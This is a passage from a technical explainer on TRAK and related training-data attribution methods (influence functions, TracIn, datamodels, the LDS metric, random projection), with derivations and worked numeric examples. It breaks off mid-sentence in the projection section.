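# TRAK: estimating which training examples shaped a model's prediction

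## What does it mean to trace a prediction back to training data?

TRAK, short for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, is a method for estimating how much each training example contributed to a particular output of a machine-learning model. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *TRAK* as a substitute for retraining a model thousands of times, which is the most dependable way to measure the effect of training data but usually takes too much computation. The wider field is called data attribution or influence analysis. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces its origins to statisticians who wanted to know which outlier was pulling a regression line away from the rest of the data. Researchers now also use it to find mislabelled or poisoned examples and to choose training data.

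The running example is a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of photographs labelled with ten classes such as dog, ship and truck. The training set, $S = \{z_1, \dots, z_n\}$, consists of 50,000 photographs with their labels, and another 10,000 are used for testing. The classifier is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as $\theta$. The loss $L(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the classifier does on an example $z$. For classifiers it is usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class.

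Training uses gradients to search for the parameters $\theta^\star(S)$ that minimize the total loss over the training set $S$. The gradient of the loss at an example $z$, $\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)$, lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter, which is how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Each training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction opposite the gradient.

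The example of interest is the one whose prediction we want to explain, usually from the test set. Attribution also requires expressing that prediction as a single number, which the model output function $f(z;\theta)$ does. This number could be the loss, but for classifiers TRAK uses the margin, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct class. The margin is 0 when $p$ is 0.5, about 2.2 when $p$ is 0.9, and about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.99.

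### The leave-one-out effect

The most direct reading of "this photograph contributed to that prediction" is counterfactual. Train the model on everything and note its output for $z$, then train it again without photograph $i$ and note the output again. The difference is the leave-one-out effect:

$$\text{LOO}_i(z) = f(z;\theta^\star(S)) - f(z;\theta^\star(S \setminus z_i)).$$

A positive value means that the example raised the output, although some papers subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign. If the margin for a test photograph of a dog is 2.2 with photograph $i$ in the training set and 1.9 without it, the effect of photograph $i$ is 0.3.

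Doing this for every training example takes $n$ retrainings. That might be feasible for a small network, but the results are also noisy. Two training runs on identical data produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, and that difference can be much larger than the effect of one photograph in 50,000. It therefore makes sense to define the target as an average over many runs, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) does.

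Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculated how many training runs are needed to estimate a closely related quantity, the change in the probability that the model classifies the test example correctly. Estimating it to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs per training example, or about five million runs for 50,000 examples and $\sigma = 0.1$. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used heavily optimised code that trains a small network on half of CIFAR-10 in 17 seconds, or 40,000 networks a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. Five million runs at that rate would take 125 days.

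### Three ways around it

Influence functions replace retraining with calculus. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the idea over from robust statistics. Instead of deleting example $i$, imagine giving it a slightly different weight, by adding $\epsilon L(z_i;\theta)$ to the average training loss. At the old optimum the gradient of the average loss was zero. The extra term upsets that balance by $\epsilon \nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta^\star)$, and the parameters must move until the curvature of the average loss restores it. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, describes that curvature, so the parameters shift by $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta^\star)$. Deleting the example amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the output gives

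$$\text{LOO}_i(z) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta^\star).$$

Park and colleagues print the formula without the factor $-1/n$, which flips every sign.

A model with one parameter illustrates the approximation. Fitting a single number $\theta$ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, with half the squared error as the loss, gives the mean, 4. If the output is $\theta$ itself, its gradient is 1. The Hessian is also 1, and the gradient of the loss at the last point is $4 - 10 = -6$, so the formula estimates the effect of that point as $6/4 = 1.5$. Deleting the point lowers the mean to 2, so the true effect is 2. In this model the formula divides by $n$ where the exact answer divides by $n-1$, so with 50,000 points the discrepancy would be negligible.

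This calculation is harder for neural networks. Building and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for $p$ parameters (here a count, not a probability), which is impractical when $p$ is in the millions. Koh and Liang avoided this by computing only products of the Hessian with vectors. On logistic regression for handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched real retraining for the 500 most influential training points on a misclassified test image. However, the derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that the parameters are at its minimum. A deep network's loss is not bowl-shaped, and training often stops before reaching a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Data Attribution* that the Hessian may then have no inverse. The usual fix is to add a constant to its diagonal, but the accuracy of the scores depends on the constant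 chosen.

TracIn drops the Hessian and follows the training run instead. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from an idealised version: every time training takes a step on example $z_i$, record how far the loss on $z$ falls, and total those falls over the run. Over all training examples the totals add up exactly to the fall in the loss on $z$ between the start of training and the end. But this would mean choosing $z$ before training begins and watching every step. The practical version uses the fact that a small step of size $\eta$ on $z_i$ lowers the loss on $z$ by roughly $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients, and evaluates that product only at saved checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_C$:

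$$\text{TracIn}(z_i, z) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \eta_c\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta_c)\cdot \nabla_\theta L(z;\theta_c).$$

A positive score marks an example that lowered the loss on $z$, a "proponent" in their vocabulary, and a negative score marks an "opponent".

This takes little compute, but it measures something other than the leave-one-out effect. If the training set holds two copies of a photograph, deleting either one changes almost nothing because the model still learns from the other, so both have leave-one-out effects near zero. TracIn credits both. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage, which is reasonable for apportioning credit, but it is a defect for someone who wants to know what deleting a photograph would do.

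Datamodels go back to retraining but get far more out of each run. Feldman and Zhang had already trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks on random subsets of the data, each with 70 percent of the examples, and compared the networks that saw a given example with those that did not. Every run then carries information about all $n$ examples at once. Ilyas and colleagues turned the comparison into a regression. Describe each subset $S_j$ by a vector $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$ with a 1 for every training example in it and a 0 for every example left out, record the output of the model trained on that subset, and find the weights $\beta$ that best predict the outputs from the vectors:

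$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\beta^\top \mathbf{1}_{S_j} - f(z;\theta^\star(S_j))\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert_1.$$

The weight $\beta_i$ is the score of example $i$. The last term penalises the total size of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero, because a prediction is not expected to depend on every training example. Their output function was a slightly different margin, the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for a wrong class.

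This method doesn't rely on derivatives or assumptions about curvature. It required training 300,000 networks on half-size subsets of CIFAR-10, which took about a week on the eight-processor machine. If each network took a full day to train on one processor, training that many would take the processor about 800 years.

Researchers in 2023 therefore had to choose between gradient-based scores, which needed only one or a few trained models but predicted poorly for deep networks, and sampling-based scores, which predicted well but needed thousands of models. Park and colleagues built TRAK to approach the accuracy of datamodels with only a handful of trained networks, by treating each network as a linear model in its gradients.

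### Adding up scores

Comparing these methods requires a common test. Looking at the top-ranked photographs is unreliable, because two pictures can look alike without either having much effect on what the model does with the other. Checking scores against true leave-one-out effects takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results, as described above. Park and colleagues instead test predictions about large changes to the training set, using a property that most attribution methods share.

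The property is additivity: the predicted effect of a group of examples is the sum of their individual scores. If $\tau_i$ is the score of example $i$ for the output on $z$, the prediction for a model trained on a subset $S'$ is

$$g(z, S') = \sum_{i\,:\,z_i \in S'} \tau_i.$$

Datamodels assume that the effects of training examples add up, since they fit a linear function. For influence functions, this follows from the first-order approximation, which treats the output as linear in the weights on the examples, as *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) also notes.

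In real training, the effect of removing several examples together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. The two copies of one photograph each have a leave-one-out effect near zero, yet deleting both may change the prediction a good deal. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite several studies in which related examples had a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate ones. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the more general point that different patterns of joint effects can share the same individual scores, in which case no sum of those scores can distinguish them.

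### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well sums of scores rank the outcomes of real retraining. To compute it for an example $z$, we draw $m$ random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, retrain several times on each, and average the outputs for $z$ over those runs. We then predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of its training examples. The LDS for $z$ is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, which is 1 if they put the subsets in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and $-1$ if the orders are reversed. A method's LDS is the average over many examples of interest. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each half the training set, and trained five models per subset. The same 500 models can be used for every example of interest and every method being compared.

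To work through a small case by hand, suppose a method gives four training examples scores of 0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0, and retraining on four subsets of two examples each produces the outputs below.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Rank | Retrained output | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0.2 | 3 | 1.1 | 2 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | 0.4 | 4 | 1.4 | 4 | 0 |
| {2, 4} | −0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
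| {3, 4} | 0.1 | 2 | 1.2 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 2. With no ties, Spearman's formula for $m$ items is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (m(m^2-1))$, which gives $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. The method ranked the best and worst subsets correctly and swapped the middle two.

The predictions differ greatly in size from the outputs (0.2 against 1.1, for instance), but this does not affect the LDS. Multiplying every score by ten would leave it at 0.8. Deng and colleagues list this among its weaknesses, since a method can rank well while badly misjudging how large the effects are. The relative sizes of the scores do matter, though. If the score of example 4 changed from 0 to 1 and the other three stayed the same, the sums would become 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1, and the LDS would drop from 0.8 to 0. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* warns that one badly scaled score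 can spoil the result for a method that has the rest right.

Four subsets are also far too few for a test. Of the 24 possible orderings of four items, four give a correlation of 0.8 or better, so random guessing would do this well one time in six. Even with many subsets, leftover noise in the retrained models' outputs pulls the measured correlation toward zero. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) calculate the size of this effect for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. When $R$ runs are averaged per subset, the measured value is the true value divided by $\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is the variance due to training randomness relative to the variance due to the choice of subset. They estimate a median $\lambda$ of 3.43 for CIFAR-10. With five runs per subset, a method that predicted the average outputs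 perfectly would therefore score about 0.77 on a typical test photograph.

A method with a high LDS can also be wrong about a particular photograph. On half of CIFAR-10, each prediction is the sum of 25,000 scores, so errors in a few of them may go unnoticed. The LDS also doesn't test whether people would find the top-ranked examples relevant, which is often what they want from attribution.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, looked at relevance directly, using influence-function methods on small language models. They trained models with and without the sentences that support a given fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and kept the facts that only the model with those sentences had learned. They inspected the ten training sentences with the highest scores for each fact. For the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19 percent of those sentences mentioned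 both entities in the fact, while 66 percent mentioned just one. A sentence about Warsaw that never mentions Poland is a poor citation for the fact, but it may still have helped the model learn it, and the LDS measures only how well a method identifies what helped.

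## How does TRAK turn a neural network into a regression on gradients?

Logistic regression is the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, and for decades statisticians have had a formula that quickly calculates how its predictions would change if one data point were missing. TRAK builds a logistic regression that behaves like the trained network close to its final parameters and then applies that formula. The derivation needs only one trained network, but Park and colleagues average the result over several because any single training run is noisy.

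### A linear model around the final parameters

A network's output is not linear in its parameters, because the weights of one layer multiply the weights of another. A linear estimate based on the output's derivatives is therefore accurate only for small changes in the weights. For example, if the output is $f = ab$ with weights $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the output is 6, and its derivatives are 3 with respect to $a$ and 2 with respect to $b$. If both weights fall by 0.1, the estimate is $6 - 0.3 - 0.2 = 5.5$, and the true value is 5.51. If both fall by 1, the estimate is 1 and the true value is 2.

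TRAK makes the same approximation, a first-order Taylor expansion, around the parameters $\theta^\star$ at which training ended:

$$f(z;\theta) \approx f(z;\theta^\star) + \nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^\star)^\top(\theta - \theta^\star).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\theta$. It depends on the photograph only through the output at $\theta^\star$, which is a fixed number, and the gradient, which takes the place of the measured variables in an ordinary regression. The entries of the gradient are called gradient features, and there is one for each parameter, so a network with a million parameters gives each photograph a million features. We write $x$ for the features of the example of interest and $x_i$ for those of training example $i$. Collecting the constants into an offset $b$ gives $f \approx x^\top\theta + b$.

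The features stay fixed while $\theta$ varies, so TRAK assumes that retraining without one photograph would change the parameters only slightly and leave the gradients mostly unchanged.

### Ten classes, one margin

A CIFAR-10 classifier computes ten raw scores $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$ and turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Linearizing all ten scores would take ten gradients per photograph, and on a dataset with a thousand classes it would take a thousand. The margin needs one. If $y$ is the correct class and $p$ its probability, then

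$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = s_y - \log\sum_{k \neq y} e^{s_k}.$$

Suppose a photograph of a dog gets raw scores of 3 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for truck, and we ignore the other classes. TRAK's margin is $3 - \log(e + 1) = 1.69$. The datamodels margin subtracts only the highest wrong score, so it would be 2. TRAK's margin is similar but smooth, and every wrong class affects it at least a little.

The margin also simplifies the loss. Solving $f = \log(p/(1-p))$ for $p$ and substituting gives

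$$-\log p = \log\left(1 + e^{-f}\right),$$

so the cross-entropy over ten classes depends on the margin and nothing else. It is also exactly the loss of a logistic regression in which the right answer is always "yes". The yes-or-no question for each training photograph is whether the model picks the correct class. With the linear approximation in place of $f$, training the network becomes the problem

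$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^n \log\left(1 + e^{-(x_i^\top\theta + b_i)}\right).$$

In an ordinary logistic regression on cats and dogs, the label determines whether a large output is good or bad. TRAK instead uses the label when computing the gradient features, so with two classes, relabelling a photograph from cat to dog reverses the sign of all its features.

The gradient of the margin is the gradient of the correct class's raw score minus a weighted average of the gradients of the wrong classes' scores, where class $k$ has weight $p_k/(1-p)$. For the dog above, cat has a weight of 0.73 and truck 0.27. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, write out this gradient for the simplest classifier with many classes, one whose raw scores are linear in the input. With three or more classes, the weights on the wrong classes change with the parameters, so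 the margin is nonlinear in the parameters even though the raw scores are linear in them. Linearizing the margin is therefore an approximation even for this simple model.

The loss and the margin have gradients that point along the same line but differ in length:

$$\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta^\star) = -(1-p_i)\,x_i.$$

The factor $1 - p_i$ is the loss weight. When the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the loss gradient is a hundredth as long as the margin gradient, and at 0.5 it is half as long. Comparing photographs by their loss gradients, as TracIn does, therefore mixes how the network represents a photograph with how well it already fits that photograph. Using the margin lets TRAK handle these as separate factors.

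### The after kernel

A linear model can make all its comparisons between examples through dot products of their features. A function that takes two examples and returns such a dot product is a kernel, and here it is

$$K(z, z') = \nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^\star)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(z';\theta^\star).$$

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) defines this kernel for a network at any point in training and proves that, in the limit of infinite width, it stays constant throughout training. A linear model in the initial gradients would then describe all of training. In finite networks the kernel changes during training, so it matters when the gradients are computed. In *Properties of the After Kernel*, Long (2021) named the kernel computed at the end of training the "after kernel", which is the "AK" in TRAK.

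Long's experiments support computing the gradients at the end of training. He trained small convolutional networks, with about 100,000 parameters, to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. At several points in training, he fitted a linear classifier to the network's gradient features. Features from a trained network gave a much lower test error than features from an untrained one, and most of the gain came within the first few passes over the data. For a good part of training, the linear classifier outperformed the network that supplied its features, until the network caught up. Long concludes that for much of training the network is in effect learning a linear model over features it formed much earlier, which is close to what TRAK assumes.

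*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a model fitted with the after kernel to the network's own training examples comes very close to the network's accuracy. But the after kernel also keeps improving as the training set grows. Computing the linear datamodeling score (LDS) involves retraining on half the data, and a network retrained this way will not form quite the same features. A linear model with frozen features can therefore match a network's accuracy and still misjudge how the network would respond to losing examples, which is what attribution has to predict.

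### Deleting an example with one Newton step

At $\theta^\star$ the gradient of the regression's total loss is $-\sum_i (1-p_i)x_i$. The network's own total loss has the same gradient there. If training has brought the network to a minimum, the regression is at its minimum too, and

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (1-p_i)\,x_i = 0.$$

Each photograph contributes a term to the parameter update that points in the direction of its features and is scaled by its loss weight. At the minimum of the loss, these terms sum to zero.

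Deleting example $i$ upsets this balance. The loss on the remaining examples has gradient $(1-p_i)x_i$ at $\theta^\star$, so the parameters have to move. Finding the new minimum exactly would take a separate run of an iterative algorithm for every deleted example. *Logistic regression diagnostics* (Pregibon, 1981) gives a formula that takes a single step of Newton's method instead. Newton's method replaces the loss with the quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at the current point, then moves to its minimum.

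In logistic regression, example $i$ contributes $r_i\,x_i x_i^\top$ to the curvature, where $r_i = p_i(1-p_i)$. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the training features and $R$ the diagonal matrix of the $r_i$. The curvature of the full loss is then $A = X^\top R X$. Deleting example $i$ removes its contribution, and the Newton step lands at

$$\theta_{-i} \approx \theta^\star - \left(A - r_i\,x_i x_i^\top\right)^{-1}(1-p_i)\,x_i.$$

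This appears to need a different matrix inverse for every training example. The Sherman-Morrison identity gets around that, because it expresses the inverse of a matrix after such a subtraction in terms of the original inverse:

$$\left(A - r_i\,x_i x_i^\top\right)^{-1} = A^{-1} + \frac{r_i\,A^{-1}x_i x_i^\top A^{-1}}{1 - r_i\,x_i^\top A^{-1}x_i}.$$

Multiply both sides by $x_i$ and write $h_i$ for the number $x_i^\top A^{-1}x_i$. The right-hand side becomes

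$$A^{-1}x_i\left(1 + \frac{r_i h_i}{1 - r_i h_i}\right) = \frac{A^{-1}x_i}{1 - r_i h_i}.$$

One inverse now serves all $n$ deletions. Multiplying the change in the parameters by the features of the example of interest gives the estimate of the leave-one-out effect:

$$f(z;\theta^\star) - f(z;\theta_{-i}) \approx \frac{x^\top A^{-1} x_i}{1 - r_i h_i}\,(1-p_i).$$

Deleting a point also removes the curvature it supplied, and the denominator corrects for this. In the earlier example of fitting one number to 1, 2, 3 and 10, every point has a single feature equal to 1 and a curvature of 1, so $A = 4$ and $h_i = 1/4$. The influence function estimated the effect of the last point as 1.5. Dividing by $1 - 1/4$ gives 2, the exact answer.

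The Newton step is exact for squared error because that loss is quadratic. The logistic loss is not quadratic, so its curvature changes as the parameters change, and the step is only approximate. Breheny writes in lecture notes on advanced regression that one-step approximations of this kind are usually pretty good, but may be quite different from the truth for a point with very large influence. Under the assumptions of Tong and colleagues, however, the leave-one-out formula adds a negligible error to TRAK, while linearization adds a large one.

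### The score itself

Park and colleagues simplify the formula in two places. They replace $R$ with the identity matrix, so that every training example counts equally in the curvature, and they set the denominator to 1. They also replace each gradient with a random projection of it, $\phi$, which has only $k$ numbers. Some compression of this kind is unavoidable: when a network has more parameters than training examples, $X^\top X$ has no inverse. With $\Phi$ for the matrix of projected training gradients, the score from one model is

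$$\tau_i(z) = \underbrace{\phi(z)^\top\left(\Phi^\top\Phi\right)^{-1}\phi_i}_{\text{kernel score}}\ \times\ \underbrace{(1-p_i)}_{\text{loss weight}}.$$

The kernel score is symmetric in the two examples, but the loss weight comes only from the training example, so the score of A on B can differ from the score of B on A. An example's kernel score with itself is its leverage.

Dropping $R$ changes the scale of the scores. Since $p(1-p)$ is never more than 1/4, the curvature of the logistic loss in any direction is at most a quarter of what $\Phi^\top\Phi$ implies, so the kernel score of an example with itself is at least four times too small. A TRAK score of 0.3 is therefore not a prediction that the margin would drop by 0.3. The LDS does not reveal this error because it does not depend on the overall scale of the scores.

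### Three examples by hand

Suppose a model has two parameters and three training examples, small enough that no projection is needed. The example of interest has features $(1, 0)$.

| Training example | Features | Loss weight | Dot product | Kernel score | TRAK score | Full Newton formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 1.25 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 | −0.333 | −0.067 | −1.67 |
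| 3 | (−2, −1) | 0.2 | −2 | −0.333 | −0.067 | −1.67 |

The matrix to invert is

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \left(X^\top X\right)^{-1} = \frac{1}{6}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the inverse by $(1, 0)$ gives $(1/3, -1/3)$. The dot products of that vector with the three feature vectors are the kernel scores, and multiplying each by its loss weight gives the TRAK scores.

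Example 2 shares no features with the example of interest, so their dot product is 0, yet its TRAK score is negative because it affects the output through example 3. Training on example 2 pushes the second parameter up, while training on example 3 pushes both parameters down. Without example 2, the second parameter falls, which raises the margin of example 3. Example 3 then pushes the first parameter down less, so the output of interest rises. The dot product misses this effect because it compares only two examples and ignores the rest of the training set.

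The matrix $X^\top X$ has an eigenvalue of 6 along the direction $(2, 1)$ and an eigenvalue of 1 along $(1, -2)$, so the training features are much more spread out in the first direction. The plain dot product for example 2 is zero because its parts along the two directions, 0.4 and −0.4, cancel. Reweighting divides each part by its eigenvalue, which gives $0.4/6 - 0.4/1 \approx -0.333$. Example 3 lies entirely along the first direction, so reweighting divides its dot product of −2 by 6.

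The last column restores both terms that TRAK drops. The probabilities of the correct class are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, so the entries of $R$ are 0.24, 0.16 and 0.16, and the denominators are 0.57, 0.21 and 0.21. The resulting estimates are much larger, and examples 2 and 3 now outweigh example 1. The estimates are still too small, because the true effects are infinite: after any one deletion, the regression can fit the two remaining examples arbitrarily closely by letting its parameters grow without limit. Both formulas get all the signs right. With only three data points, every point has the very large influence that Breheny warns about.

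The three TRAK scores add up to zero. This follows from the balance of pulls at the minimum, since

$$\sum_i \tau_i(z) = x^\top\left(X^\top X\right)^{-1}\sum_i (1-p_i)\,x_i = 0.$$

For any example of interest, the scores of the training examples that raised the output and those that lowered it sum to zero. The sum over half the training set is therefore minus the sum over the other half. It predicts how the output of a model trained on that half compares with the outputs of models trained on other halves, not the output itself. In real networks, the scores cancel only roughly because training usually stops before the total gradient reaches zero.

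### The same formula as an influence function

The influence function of Koh and Liang starts from the network's own loss and never mentions a regression, but it leads to nearly the same place. Their formula needs the Hessian. For a loss that depends on the parameters only through the margin, the Hessian of one example has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta^2 L(z_i;\theta^\star) = p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top - (1-p_i)\,\nabla_\theta^2 f(z_i;\theta^\star).$$

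The first part is the curvature of the logistic loss, and the second comes from the network's own nonlinearity. Dropping the second part is the Gauss-Newton approximation. A linear model has no such part to begin with, so making this approximation to the Hessian amounts to linearizing the network. The average Hessian becomes $H \approx \frac{1}{n}X^\top R X$, and putting it into the influence function together with $\nabla_\theta L = -(1-p_i)x_i$ gives

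$$-\frac{1}{n}\,x^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta^\star) \approx x^\top\left(X^\top R X\right)^{-1}x_i\,(1-p_i).$$

This is the Newton formula without its denominator, because the influence function extrapolates from a tiny change in an example's weight, while the Newton step removes the example entirely.

Unlike a deep network's full Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix $X^\top R X$ cannot have downward curvature, because every example adds a non-negative amount in every direction. It can still have flat directions, so other influence-function methods keep the constant on the diagonal. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) places several of those methods in one framework, in which single-model TRAK is the case with projected gradients, no constant on the diagonal and the identity in place of $R$.

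They also allow for networks that have not reached a minimum. The influence function then gains an extra term, which depends on how far the parameters would still move if training on the full dataset continued. Existing methods, including TRAK, leave that term out.

Wei and colleagues then trained a finished model further with and without a given example, and averaged the difference in the loss on a test example over 100 random orderings of the data. They did this with models for tabular, image and text data, including a network trained on CIFAR-10. Single-model TRAK did not approximate these differences well. Plain dot products of gradients were among the closest matches at first, but they became less accurate as the further training went on.

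This does not settle how well TRAK predicts the effect of retraining from scratch. A short stretch of further training takes a few more gradient steps, and to first order the effect of an example on those steps is its dot product with the example of interest. Retraining from scratch depends on the final parameters, and the inverse matrix should help there. Wei and colleagues point out that their measure is not the LDS, and that TRAK, which is designed to average over many models, had only one. Anyone who downloads a finished model and cannot retrain it also has only one.

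### Which terms matter

Park and colleagues measured how much each term contributed by changing the formula one piece at a time. They used CIFAR-2, which has the 10,000 training photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, and projected the gradients to 2,000 dimensions.

| Version of the score | LDS |
|---|---|
| TRAK (kernel score × loss weight) | 0.499 |
| With the leverage denominator restored | 0.499 |
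| With $R$ restored | 0.403 |
| Without the loss weights | 0.391 |
| Without reweighting by the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

Without the inverse matrix, the score reduces to dot products between gradients and loses almost all of its ability to predict retraining. This is probably because a few directions dominate every dot product, as $(2, 1)$ did in the small example, so differences between individual photographs have little effect until the inverse scales those directions down. Long cites earlier experiments consistent with this, in which a few of the after kernel's eigenvalues made up much of their total.

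Removing the loss weights reduces the LDS less, by about a fifth. The kernel score alone ranks subsets fairly well, but it gives a photograph that the network fits almost perfectly as much weight as one it still gets wrong.

On CIFAR-2, restoring the denominator makes little difference, but restoring $R$ makes the results clearly worse. This is odd, since restoring $R$ brings the formula closer to the derived one. Tong and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both report that replacing $R$ with the identity made little practical difference. The reason for the CIFAR-2 result may be that $R$ weighs the examples so unevenly. A photograph with a probability of 0.5 has an entry of 0.25, and one with a probability of 0.999 has an entry of 0.001, so the first counts 250 times as much. Once a network fits most of its training set nearly perfectly, $X^\top R X$ depends mainly on the few photographs that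 the network fits less well, and an inverse based on so few examples is likely to be erratic. The ablation does not test this explanation.

The denominator is easier to account for. Leverages add up to the number of features, so with 2,000 features and 10,000 photographs the average leverage is 0.2. If most photographs are near the average, the denominator multiplies nearly every score by about the same factor, and multiplying all the scores by the same factor doesn't change the LDS. The denominator could still matter to someone interested in the few photographs with unusually high leverage.

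### Gradients from every layer

Computing a gradient with respect to every parameter takes far more work than reading off the network's last layer, and many tools for finding similar images use only the last layer. When Park and colleagues tried both kinds of features in the same formula on CIFAR-10, the full gradients reached an LDS of 0.413 and the last-layer features reached 0.120.

That gap is larger than research on accuracy would suggest. Long similarly compared the after kernel with a kernel built only from the activations of the last hidden layer, and found that the second approximated the first well for his convolutional networks. On cats and dogs, linear classifiers built on the full gradients were more accurate for a while, but those built on the last layer eventually caught up. The last layer seems to hold most of what a linear model needs to classify photographs, but a training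 photograph also adjusts all the layers beneath it. Only the full gradients can show when two photographs affect a prediction through the same early filters.

### What the linear model leaves out

TRAK's regression uses gradient features from the end of training and, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, does not model how those features formed. Suppose that several hundred photographs of dogs taught a filter in an early layer to respond to fur, and that the network soon fitted all of them with a probability of 0.999. Each photograph would have a loss weight of 0.001 at the end of training, so TRAK would give it almost no credit for any prediction, even though a network that had never seen these photographs might lack the filter altogether. Long found that the kernel takes shape in the first few passes over the data, which suggests that TRAK does not account for a short but important part of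 training.

The linear model should be less accurate for large changes to the training set than for small ones. Deleting one photograph out of 50,000 is unlikely to change which features a network learns, but deleting half of them may well do so, as the growth of the after kernel with dataset size suggests. The LDS tests predictions about deletions of that size, so an LDS around 0.4 or 0.5 reflects errors in the linear model as well as noise in the retrained networks.

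TRAK also needs derivatives. It does not work on decision trees or random forests, which have no gradient with respect to their parameters, whereas datamodels work for any model that can be retrained. The output function must be differentiable too. Whether a classifier labels a photograph correctly is a step function from 0 to 1, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so TRAK has to use the margin instead of correctness.

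## What does random projection keep, and how large must it be?

TRAK shortens each gradient to $k$ numbers, where $k$ is the projection dimension. This gives TRAK a matrix it can invert and saves space. For a network with a million parameters, the gradients of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs contain 50 billion numbers, or about 200 gigabytes at four bytes each, and $X^\top X$ has a trillion entries. Park and colleagues used 20,000 dimensions for CIFAR-10, which reduces the gradients to 4 gigabytes and the matrix to 1.6 gigabytes.

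### Random weighted sums

Let $d$ be the number of parameters. The projection uses a matrix $P$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It replaces each gradient with

$$\phi(z) = P^\top \nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^\star).$$

Each of the $k$ new numbers is a random weighted sum of all $d$ derivatives. A single sum has no meaning on its own, but the same matrix supplies the weights for every example, so similar gradients produce similar sums.

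Suppose $g$ and $g'$ are two gradients and $w$ is one column of $P$. Over the random draws, the product $(w\cdot g)(w\cdot g')$ averages exactly $g\cdot g'$. The dot product of the two projected gradients adds up $k$ of these products, so dividing it by $k$ gives an average of $k$ unbiased estimates. The standard deviation of that average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2\lVert g'\rVert^2 + (g\cdot g')^2}{k}}.$$

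If two gradients have length 1 and are at right angles, randomly projecting them to $k$ dimensions typically changes their dot product by about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.016 for 4,000 dimensions and 0.007 for 20,000. This error does not depend on the number of parameters, so a gradient with a billion entries needs no more dimensions than one with a million for the same accuracy.

The error depends on the lengths of the gradients and very little on their dot product. If two gradients of length 1 have a dot product of 0.5, projecting them to 4,000 dimensions gives an estimate of about 0.5 ± 0.02. If their dot product is 0.005, the error is about the same size, so the estimate is mostly noise.

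The 1984 Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma extends this from one pair to a whole dataset. For any $n$ vectors, a projection dimension on the order of $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to preserve all the distances between them to within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$, with high probability. Dot products follow from distances, because $2\,g\cdot g' = \lVert g\rVert^2 + \lVert g'\rVert^2 - \lVert g-g'\rVert^2$. Going from 50,000 photographs to 500,000 raises the logarithm only from 10.8 to 13.1.

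Park and colleagues argue that dot products are all the linear model needs. If training takes very small steps and the gradients stay fixed, the output for an example $z$ changes over time at the rate

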